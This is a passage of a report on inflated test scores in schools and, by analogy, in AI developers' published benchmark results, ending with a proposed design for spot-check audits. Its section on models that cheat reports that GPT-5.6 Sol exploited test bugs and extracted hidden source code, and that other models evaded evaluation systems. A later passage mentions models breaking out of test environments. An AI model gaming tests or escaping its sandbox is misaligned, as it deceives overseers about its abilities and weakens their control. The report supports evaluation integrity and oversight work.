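Courts have generally upheld ETS's procedures. In 1983 a New Jersey judge upheld them against four members of the Millburn High School tennis team who had taken the SAT together under their coach's supervision (Education Week, 1983). He found no departures from the procedures that had unfairly affected the students.

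Brian Dalton was a high school student in Queens whose combined SAT score rose from 620 in May 1991 to 1,030 in November. The 410-point rise exceeded the 350 points at which ETS automatically reviewed a score. ETS staff thought the handwriting on the two answer sheets differed, and a handwriting examiner agreed. The New York Court of Appeals' *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995) describes what happened next.

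ETS offered Dalton a free retest, along with options much like those at Garfield. He chose to send evidence instead. Documents showed that he had mononucleosis when he took the first test, and his practice results from a preparation course matched his higher score. A proctor remembered him at the second test, as did two students, one of whom had not known him before. His family's handwriting examiner concluded that he had filled in both sheets. ETS hired a second examiner, who agreed with its first, and ETS continued to question the score.

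At trial, several members of ETS's review board testified that evidence of Dalton's presence was irrelevant to the handwriting question, and that only a successful retest would validate his score. The court found that ETS had broken its contract by ignoring this evidence, because it had promised to consider relevant information. ETS had told Dalton that it suspected an impostor, so the accounts of witnesses who saw him in the room were relevant. However, ETS didn't have to prove that Dalton cheated or investigate his evidence. It could cancel the score if it weighed the evidence in good faith and still had doubts.

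*Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* (Ponessa, 1996) reports that the court split 5–2 and that both sides claimed victory. The court did not make ETS release Dalton's score, because it thought that forcing ETS to vouch for a score it doubted would undermine everyone else's. Dalton won only a proper review, four years after the test. By then he had gone to college on the lower score, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y. High Court Hears Case of SAT Scores*.

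The New York State law on canceled scores gives test-takers more protection than Dalton's contract did. The agency must send a full written summary of its evidence and allow 15 working days for a reply. If it then finds substantial evidence against the score, the test-taker can choose to get a refund, take a free private retest, or go to arbitration or court. If the retest score is higher than the disputed score, the agency must report the retest score.

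An accused teacher can't take the test herself, so her case depends on how her students do on a retest that the district has told them won't count, whereas Garfield's students knew that theirs would. She also may never see the evidence. In Atlanta, teachers and principals first saw their schools' erasure figures when the governor's investigators showed them. A district could give teachers some of the protections that New York gives test-takers, including a written summary of the statistics and the right to ask for a prompt retest alongside control classes. An honest teacher would have good reason to ask for a retest, but refusing one shouldn't count for much against her, since she might reasonably fear that her students wouldn't try.

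## Independent retests that measure a whole school system

A retest can help show whether one teacher cheated, but a government may need to know how far its official scores overstate what all its students can do. To find out, it should retest schools chosen at random. The 16-point reading drop in Chicago's most suspicious classes doesn't show how far scores were overstated across the city, because Jacob and Levitt chose those classes for their unusual results.

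A fairly small random sample of schools is enough to estimate the average score inflation across a whole system. Suppose the schools in a large state inflate their scores by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between schools. If the state retests 280 random schools, the typical error in its estimate of the average is 15/√280, or 0.9 points. That error is nearly the same whether the state has 5,000 schools or 100,000.

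Random sampling works badly where cheating is rare. If 3 percent of Chicago's classes had scores that were 16 points too high, the city's average was only about 0.5 points too high. Honest classes' scores also vary between two tests. If they vary by 6 points, a random sample of 100 classes has a typical error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the inflation it is meant to detect. A targeted sample like Chicago's is more useful there because it at least finds the cheaters.

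In Chicago's retests, the classes not suspected of cheating showed how much scores fall when a test does not count. If most schools in a system inflate their scores, a random sample contains few honest schools for this comparison, so researchers need another way to tell how much of a drop comes from inflation and how much from lower effort.

### The same questions a month later in Madhya Pradesh

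In 2011 the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began giving an annual test, Pratibha Parv, to every student in grades one to eight of its government schools. The test covers six to seven million children in about 110,000 schools. The results do not affect students' promotion or teachers' pay, and teachers supervise and grade the test in their own schools.

Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, compared official results from January 2017 with a test that their own staff gave and graded a month later. The second test repeated some of the official multiple-choice questions, so they could compare each child's answers to the same question. They had usable data from 283 schools and matched the multiple-choice answers of 3,435 students across the two tests.

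| | Mathematics | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, official test | 64.0% | 71.7% |
| Correct answers, independent retest | 25.1% | 37.9% |
| Difference | 38.9 points | 33.8 points |
| Difference in middle-school grades without extra safeguards | 54.1 points | 35.8 points |
| Difference in grade 8, with extra safeguards | 30.6 points | 9.4 points |

If the mathematics questions had four options each, children guessing at random would have gotten 25 percent right, about the same as these children did in February. A correct answer in January was also a very weak sign that the child knew the material. In the middle-school grades without extra safeguards, students with a correct mathematics answer in the official records were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than other students to get the same question right on the retest.

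February scores could also have been lower because the retest was a surprise and did not count, whereas schools knew the date of the official test and could prepare for it. To judge how much this mattered, Singh and Berg used grade 8, the only grade for which the state had introduced several versions of the test booklet and had a different school grade the answers. In Hindi, these safeguards cut the difference between the two tests from 35.8 points to 9.4. If eighth graders lost about as much effort and preparation as sixth and seventh graders did, these factors explain at most 9.4 of the 35.8 points. The same reasoning gives a much looser limit in mathematics, 30.6 of 54.1 points, because a large difference remained despite the safeguards and could reflect either remaining cheating or lower effort.

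Observers watched the official test in 51 classrooms at 17 other schools and saw students copying in 50 of them. In 20 classrooms, the teacher left for part of the test. Some teachers gave hints or helped children erase and correct answers, even though they knew outsiders were watching.

Absences are a bigger problem for a surprise retest than for an announced one. Nearly all students took the official test, but only about 53 percent were at school for the retest. The comparison uses only children who took both tests, so absences can't have created the gap between official and retest scores, but the result may not hold for the children who were away. Those who came were slightly stronger students than the rest, and the score gap was largest among weak students (over 40 points for the bottom tenth in Hindi, under 15 for the top tenth). Singh and Berg therefore think their figures modestly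 understate the inflation. The schools were all in 10 of the state's 51 districts, although their average official score, 68.6, was almost the same as the state's 69.0.

Chicago's teachers risked their jobs if their students' scores stayed low. Madhya Pradesh had no formal reward for high scores and no penalty for false ones. One teacher told interviewers that if he reported his students' true level, somebody from the administration would come "with a stick" to ask why. Singh and Berg suggest that inflating scores is the easier choice even when nobody gains much from it, because honest grading takes work and may bring trouble from officials. Between 2012 and 2016 the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21 percent to 3 percent. But in an independent household survey, the share of third graders in government schools who could read a second-grade text rose only from 7 to 10 percent.

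### Paper against tablets in Andhra Pradesh

Singh (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Myths of Official Measurement*, tested a way to prevent the inflation. In February 2019, fourth graders in one district of Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, took the same tests in mathematics, English and Telugu, the state language. Singh and the state government randomly assigned groups of neighboring schools to paper or tablet testing. In 768 schools, the staff gave the tests on paper and sent the answers away for grading. In the other 1,694, a local education official brought tablets that showed each child one question at a time and took them away afterward, so teachers could not change answers and copying was harder.

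Students who took the tests on paper scored 28 percentage points higher in mathematics, 26 higher in English and 21 higher in Telugu than those who took them on tablets. Some of this gap could exist because nine-year-olds find tablets confusing, so Singh's team retested children on paper within two weeks, under its own supervision, in 117 randomly chosen schools from both groups. In the paper schools, official scores were 16 to 20 points above the retest. In the tablet schools, they were 2 to 4 points below it, a difference that could be due to chance.

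The tablet schools provide a comparison group with honest scores, which Madhya Pradesh lacked. If children had tried much less on the retest, scores in the tablet schools should have dropped too. Lower effort could still explain the drop in the paper schools if the tablets had confused children enough to hide a similar drop in the tablet schools, but that confusion would have had to lower scores by nearly 20 points. The real inflation may have been larger than the retest shows, because teachers in the paper schools could have kept spare booklets and gone over the questions before the retest. Students from those schools did somewhat better on the retest than students from the tablet schools.

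Singh also used the retest to check a statistical method for flagging classrooms that Angrist, Battistin and Vuri (2017) had used on Italian data in *In a Small Moment*. The method looks for classes with high scores, little variation between students, few blanks and similar answers. It flagged 38 to 43 percent of classrooms that took the test on paper, compared with 2 to 5 percent of those that used tablets. In the retested schools that it flagged, official scores were 17 to 21 points too high. In the others, official and retest scores differed little on average. Chicago's retest couldn't check its unflagged classes this well, because it included only 24 randomly chosen ones. If almost nobody cheated on the tablets, the 2 to 5 percent is a rough estimate of how often the method flags honest classes.

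The results also showed that schools with more official visits did not have noticeably less score inflation, which weakens the case for relying on ordinary inspections. Inflation was 3 to 8 points greater in private schools than in government schools. The state wanted to send parents report cards comparing all the schools in their area, and the inflated scores would have made private schools look better than they were.

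Singh argues that detecting and punishing individual cheaters suits places like Chicago, where few teachers cheat. Where two in five classrooms are suspect, he thinks it is better to change how everyone takes the test, and to measure the overall level with independent tests of random samples. He estimates that testing on tablets could cost about 50 cents per student. His experiment covered only one round of testing, and he warns that teachers may eventually find ways around the tablets, so he recommends repeating the random retests after any such reform.

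### Outside examiners chosen by lot in Italy

A government can also measure score inflation without a second test. Italy's testing agency, INVALSI, sent outside examiners to randomly chosen schools, where they monitored some classes during the national test while the school's own teachers supervised the others. Both groups took the same test under otherwise equal conditions, so lower effort on a retest or absence on a second day could not bias the comparison.

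Brunello, Bertoni and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat is Near the Mice Won’t Play*, found that an examiner in the classroom lowered the proportion of correct answers by 5.5 to 8.5 percent, depending on the grade and the test, compared with classes in schools that had no examiner. They split this into two parts:

- Classes with an examiner did 4.3 to 6.6 percent worse than unmonitored classes in the same school.
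- Those unmonitored classes did 1.2 to 1.9 percent worse than unmonitored classes in schools without an examiner.

Because of the second effect, comparing classes only within each school would have made the inflation look smaller, since the teachers used as the baseline were already behaving better. Brunello and colleagues concluded from other evidence that the examiners lowered scores by reducing cheating, rather than by making children nervous or distracting them. An examiner may not stop every kind of cheating, so the true inflation could be larger than these figures. Even so, it seems to have been far smaller than in either Indian state.

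Because the agency assigned examiners at random in several years, researchers could also test whether score inflation returned after the examiners left. Bertoni and Brunello (2021), in *Does monitoring deter future cheating?*, found that scores were still less inflated a year after an examiner's visit, but that the effect had gone by the second year. In the working-paper version, they called monitoring "a symptomatic treatment rather than a cure". Based on these results, an agency that wanted honest scores everywhere would have to send an examiner to each school about every second year.

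Fear of punishment may not have been the main reason for score inflation in Italy. The tests had no formal consequences for teachers' pay or students' careers, although many people expected that officials might someday use them to judge teachers. Angrist and colleagues concluded that in southern Italy, false scores came more from teachers shirking than from deliberate cheating. Transcribing children's answers honestly is tedious, and a teacher who takes a shortcut can produce suspiciously good answers without caring much about the result. If this is right, threatening to dismiss teachers would be a poor remedy, and having someone else transcribe the answers might work better.

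### Indonesia moves its national exam to computers

Indonesia's ninth graders had more reason to cheat than the children in India or Italy, because their national exam scores largely determined which senior secondary schools would admit them. In 2015 the education ministry gave every school an "integrity index" based on suspicious answer patterns. A third of the schools scored below 70, which the ministry treated as strong evidence of cheating. The ministry shared the index with local governments but punished nobody. Over the next year the index barely changed at most schools, which suggests that knowing about the problem was not enough to stop the cheating.

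The ministry also began moving the exam to computers that year. The computer drew different questions for each student from a bank of 30,000 per subject and graded the answers automatically, so neither teachers nor students could prepare an answer key. Only 40 schools took part at first, but by 2019, 78 percent of the country's junior secondary schools did. Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, compared schools that switched between 2017 and 2019 with schools that were still using paper in 2019.

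In the first year after a school switched, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points out of 100 relative to paper schools. This average includes both honest and cheating schools, and scores fell further in schools with a low integrity index. Students' unfamiliarity with computers might have contributed, so the researchers also looked at whether schools already had a computer lab in 2015. Their model predicts an average drop of 6.6 points. The predicted drop would be 5.8 points if all schools had behaved like those with labs, and 3.4 if all had behaved like those with a high integrity index. Cheating therefore accounts for about 3.2 points and a lack of computers for about 0.8. The remaining 2.6 points or so might come from cheating that the index missed or from some other effect of taking the exam on a screen.

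This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment because schools applied to switch, and those with computers and reliable electricity went first. The exam also tested different students each year. The researchers checked that scores in the two groups had moved together before the switch, which makes it less likely that the schools were already following different trends but can't rule it out. The estimate excludes the 22 percent of schools that stayed on paper, which were more often rural and poorly equipped.

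It was harder to establish whether the drop lasted. In an earlier version of the research, *From Cheating to Learning?*, scores appeared to recover within two years, as if students had started studying instead of cheating. The 2024 article no longer supports that interpretation. As more schools in a district moved to computers, the remaining paper schools also cheated less, perhaps because their proctors came from schools that could no longer cheat. Their scores fell, which made the computer schools seem to be catching up. After correcting for this, Berkhout and colleagues found no return of score inflation and no improvement in learning over three years. Indonesia abolished the exam from 2020, so researchers can't follow the schools for longer.

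### Whether inflated scores still rank schools correctly

If every school inflated its scores by 20 points, officials could still tell which schools were weakest. In Madhya Pradesh, Singh and Berg found that the official scores partly preserved the schools' ranking. A school that ranked 10 percentiles higher than another on the retest ranked about 4.5 percentiles higher in the official mathematics scores, and 5.7 higher in Hindi. Singh and Berg warn that this may only be because the state paid attention to whether schools passed. If officials started rewarding high ranks, teachers would have a reason to distort those too.

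Rankings are less reliable where cheating is concentrated in particular regions. In *Counting Rotten Apples*, Battistin, De Nadai and Vuri (2017) used the random examiners to estimate Italian elementary schools' true scores and found that the ranking of regions reversed once they allowed for manipulation. In Indonesia, the research institute SMERU (2020) found that at least three quarters of junior secondary schools had suspicious answers in 118 of 514 districts. Among districts that had moved entirely to computer-based testing by 2019, ranks in 2015 and 2019 were almost unrelated (correlation −0.1). Schools kept much the same order within their districts (correlation 0.68), probably because neighboring schools had cheated to a similar extent.

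Those reversals matter for how governments spend money. On Indonesia's paper exam, schools in the richest fifth of districts scored only 0.5 points above those in the poorest fifth, but on the computer exam the gap was 6.2 points. A ministry relying on the paper results would have seen little reason to send extra help to poor districts. In southern Italy, students in small classes had higher scores, but Angrist and colleagues found that score manipulation was also more common in small classes and accounted for the entire apparent benefit. Taken at face value, the scores would have supported hiring more teachers.

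## Reruns of AI developers' reported results so far

AI developers mostly test their own models and grade the results themselves. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. The developer sends the questions to the model through a harness, software that passes on the instructions, supplies tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The developer then publishes the reported result, usually a percentage. Developers often decide for themselves how long a model may work on each question, whereas teachers get a test with the time limit already set.

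These scores help sell models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that benchmark results also inform the company's decisions about safety and release. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI treated its three GPT-5.6 models as "High" risks in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement, and chose their safeguards accordingly. A developer can therefore gain from a high score in mathematics and from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas Chicago's teachers gained only from high scores.

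### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath's problems, when no other model had solved more than about 2 percent. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

OpenAI had said that its figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each question. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the version OpenAI released used less computing power, and the December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The 25 percent score may well have been honest, but OpenAI got it with a system that customers could not use.

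Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds two possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better harness, and it tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. If the 290 included all of the earlier 180, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 10 percent of the 290 gets 29 right, which is only 16 percent of 180 even if all 29 were among OpenAI's problems. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since the typical error in the difference between two such scores is less than 4 points. The remaining possible reasons are the computing power, the harness and the change of model, and Epoch could not separate their effects because it had no part in OpenAI's runs.

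The dispute was sharper because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was involved. OpenAI was like a school that keeps a copy of the exam and the answer key, but that doesn't mean it used them.

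Epoch can check for this by comparing a model's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

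If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the first column. It did in the easier tiers, but in Tier 4 it did worse on them, by a larger margin. Neither difference is statistically significant. The check could easily have missed moderate inflation, because the typical error in the 10-point gap is about 7.5 points.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

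LMArena rates AI models by having users ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 percent of the time. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 for what it called an "experimental chat version", which put it in second place.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download was different from the experimental one Meta had entered, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena announced tighter rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules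 had not expressly forbidden customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The votes for the experimental version were real, so rerunning that version would probably have confirmed its rating. But Meta released a different model from the one it tested. Part of the experimental version's advantage came from how its answers looked. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

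Developers could also test several versions in private before choosing one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that some companies did this much more than others, and that Meta did it just before the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the top scorer inflates scores even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves a rating by 10 points. The highest-rated version will be rated about 15 points too high on average, and its rating should drop on a second test, as a lucky classroom's scores do.

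### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent under its Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in how much the model can carry over from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of letting the model lose them. OpenAI had tried a similar change that July on its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*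 (2026):

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent under the adapter. Under the Standard harness it scored 35.2 percent at "none" but 17.5 percent at "low", so small changes in settings can have odd effects.

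Neither score is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the adapter is closer to what users get, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses the same memory features. But many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

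Outside testers can also make a score too low by accident. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 Tier 4 problems in July 2025, network errors and timeouts interrupted eight problems, which Epoch generally counted as wrong. Epoch later let models use ten times as much text because they kept reaching the limit. Results also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, going by the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

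### Faulty questions and leaked answers

If a benchmark contains faulty questions, an exact rerun will reproduce the developer's score, including any error those questions caused. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 others, or 42 percent in all, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Programming benchmarks had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because a solution didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned.

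That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. A score in the nineties would then have been suspicious. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Some of those successes probably came from training on the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some tasks. This resembles a class that has practiced on the real exam questions, though it can happen without anyone planning it.

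OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 it withdrew the advice after estimating that about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks, more than the roughly 70 percent that worked properly. Some of the extra passes don't involve cheating, because some tests check too little and accept incomplete work, but others may. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

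Testing models on new questions avoids the problem of leaked answers, much as a parallel form does in schools. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new arithmetic word problems modeled on a public set called GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but many of the leading ones did about as well on both sets. The comparison was informative because the researchers had tried to match GSM8K's difficulty.

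More recent sets of new questions are mostly much harder, so they are less useful for checking whether an earlier score was inflated. The second batch of "First Proof", a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in June 2026. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right. With ten questions the typical error is about 15 points, which is too large to check a reported result even if the difficulty matched. Epoch's held-out FrontierMath problems are a better successor to GSM1k, because they belong to the same benchmark as the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

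### Models that cheat on the test

A model can also cheat without its developer intending it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

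METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

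METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Even the usual method is debatable, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. A developer that ran the same tasks and counted passes would have reported the highest figure without any wrongdoing by its staff. An outsider would need the record of what the model did on each task, as well as the score, to notice the problem.

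METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. So its conclusion wasn't a fully independent check of OpenAI's results.

The security company Gray Swan has since compared how often models exploit gaps in a test instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A model's rate could be quite different on another benchmark, and METR thinks the wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. But with differences this large, two developers could run the same benchmark in the same way and one could get a much more inflated score.

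### Who can check a developer's score

Once a model is on sale, anyone with enough money can test it. Epoch does this regularly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model it tracks on SWE-Bench Pro with the same setup, which it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. These outside groups can measure the released model, but they can't reproduce a launch score if the developer used a private harness or a version it never sold.

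Outside testers need the developer's cooperation for anything more. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Money can also complicate these arrangements. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, though Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and says it publishes results regardless of how the model does.

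Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, often before release and with the developers' consent. The institutes mostly use their own tasks and focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking. This is closer to giving students a different exam than to retesting them, so it rarely shows whether a published benchmark score was right.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand access to a model, but the unit that would evaluate it had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

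So far the Commission has mostly sent questions. Its AI Office issued the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered how companies used outside experts to test their models, which the law requires for very capable ones. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had broken out of their test environments, and that the Commission had learned of some of these incidents from the press. Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible and that several American states were already investigating.

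It is unclear how far the EU's powers cover a developer's own testing. The law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt it covers the recent escapes. A Commission official argued that it could apply if an escape affected the European market. The law more clearly covers reruns of a released model, but developers produce the scores they announce at launch before the model goes on sale.

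## Designing a spot check of reported AI results

Outside testers have mostly rerun results that somebody already found impressive or doubtful, such as o3's score on FrontierMath. A spot check on Chicago's model would choose results by a stated rule, include some that nobody doubts, and rerun all of them in the same way. The unit would be one model's reported result on one benchmark, much as Chicago's was one class on one subject test. Nobody seems to have tried the whole design on AI developers, so it is an inference from Chicago, but testers have tried several of its parts:

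| Step | Chicago in 2002 | Counterpart for AI | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Large gains and odd answers | Sudden gains, signs of memorized questions, hard questions solved while easy ones fail | Tests for memorized questions, with mixed results |
| Controls | Good teachers' classes and random classes | Large gains without other signs, and random results | Matched questions, but apparently not models chosen this way |
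| Second test | Another form of the Iowa test | New questions built like the old ones | Yes, for a few benchmarks |
| Supervision | Central-office staff | Outside staff, the released model and an agreed setup | Outside staff often, an agreed setup rarely |

The auditors would have to rerun the control models themselves, because published scores may come from different setups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight included any third-party evaluation.

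### What could flag a result

A sudden gain is a weaker warning sign for an AI model than for a class. Chicago could rank each class's gain against those of about 1,000 others in the same grade, but developers release models at irregular intervals, using very different amounts of computing, and a large jump is often real progress. A fairer comparison might be with the same model's gains on other benchmarks of the same skill. If a model gains 20 points on one programming benchmark and 5 on each of three others, the 20-point gain is worth checking, although the developer may simply have trained the model for that kind of task.

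In Chicago's retest, the best predictor of a drop in a class's scores was that its students had gotten hard questions right and easy ones wrong. To use this sign on AI, auditors would need to judge difficulty by how well other models do on each question, because some questions that people find easy are hard for models. OpenAI used an extreme version of this sign when it noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved programming problems that should have been almost impossible. Milder versions appear to be untested.

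The most developed flags are contamination tests, which look for signs that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. One of them, CoDeC, measures how well the model predicts the text of a benchmark question, with and without another question from the same benchmark as an example. The example should help if the benchmark is new to the model, but it adds little and may even interfere if the model has memorized the benchmark. CoDeC's score is the share of questions on which the example made the predictions worse. A score above 0.8 counts as contamination and one below 0.6 as none. Another method, dataset inference, checks whether a benchmark looks more familiar to the model than similar text that it certainly hasn't seen.

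Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models whose training data was largely known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent, and some of the other results were inconclusive rather than wrong. Dataset inference did well when the comparison text closely resembled the suspect text, with 28 right answers out of 32. But it also indicated that three sizes of the OLMo 2 model had trained on parts of two benchmarks that were not in their training data, probably because the comparison questions differed in style or difficulty. CoDeC could not identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one benchmark and find unusual ones, which is roughly how Jacob and Levitt used their ranks.

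These methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, and developers often don't reveal them. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, worked around this by counting only whether the model's top guess for the next word was right, with and without related documents in front of it. Their score is

share made worse = guesses that went from right to wrong / all guesses that changed.

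In one patent from a small model's training data, the extra context corrected 2 guesses and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a newer patent that the model had not seen, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09. About nine in ten guesses don't change, so the test uses only 16 positions per document where a change is likely. Checking 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open models, the test scored a dataset the model had trained on higher than one it hadn't about 95 percent of the time. At a cutoff where it wrongly flagged 5 percent of unseen datasets, it caught 89 percent of those the model had trained on. If one reported result in ten were contaminated, about two thirds of the flags would be correct.

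Current commercial models are much harder to test. Lau and colleagues tried five, and the results for two Claude models were unusable because the models mostly answered like an assistant instead of continuing the text. The other three scored about the same on old, widely copied datasets as on material from 2026. A very capable model already predicts ordinary text so well that few of its guesses change. The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature some companies have withdrawn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that ten detection methods often did little better than chance on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

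Checking whether the answers *could* have reached a model is easier but flags almost everything. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked nine benchmark setups on a public leaderboard for AI agents for leaks through the training data, a web search during the test, and the test software. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of setup and route, but they confirmed leaks in only four setups, all through the test software.

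### Choosing which results to rerun

Chicago's groups carry over with small changes:

- **Flagged results**, with signs of memorized questions or other odd patterns, whether or not the score rose sharply.
- **Large gains without other signs**, the counterpart of the good teachers' classes.
- **Random results**, drawn from everything that developers published in, say, the past year.
- **Tips** from employees, benchmark authors or competitors.

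The controls with large gains matter because developers may publish the best of several attempts, as Meta did on LMArena. Such a score should fall on a rerun even if nobody cheated, because it is partly luck, which randomly chosen results would mostly lack. A competitor's tip may be self-interested, so auditors should keep tipped results separate from flagged ones, as Chicago did.

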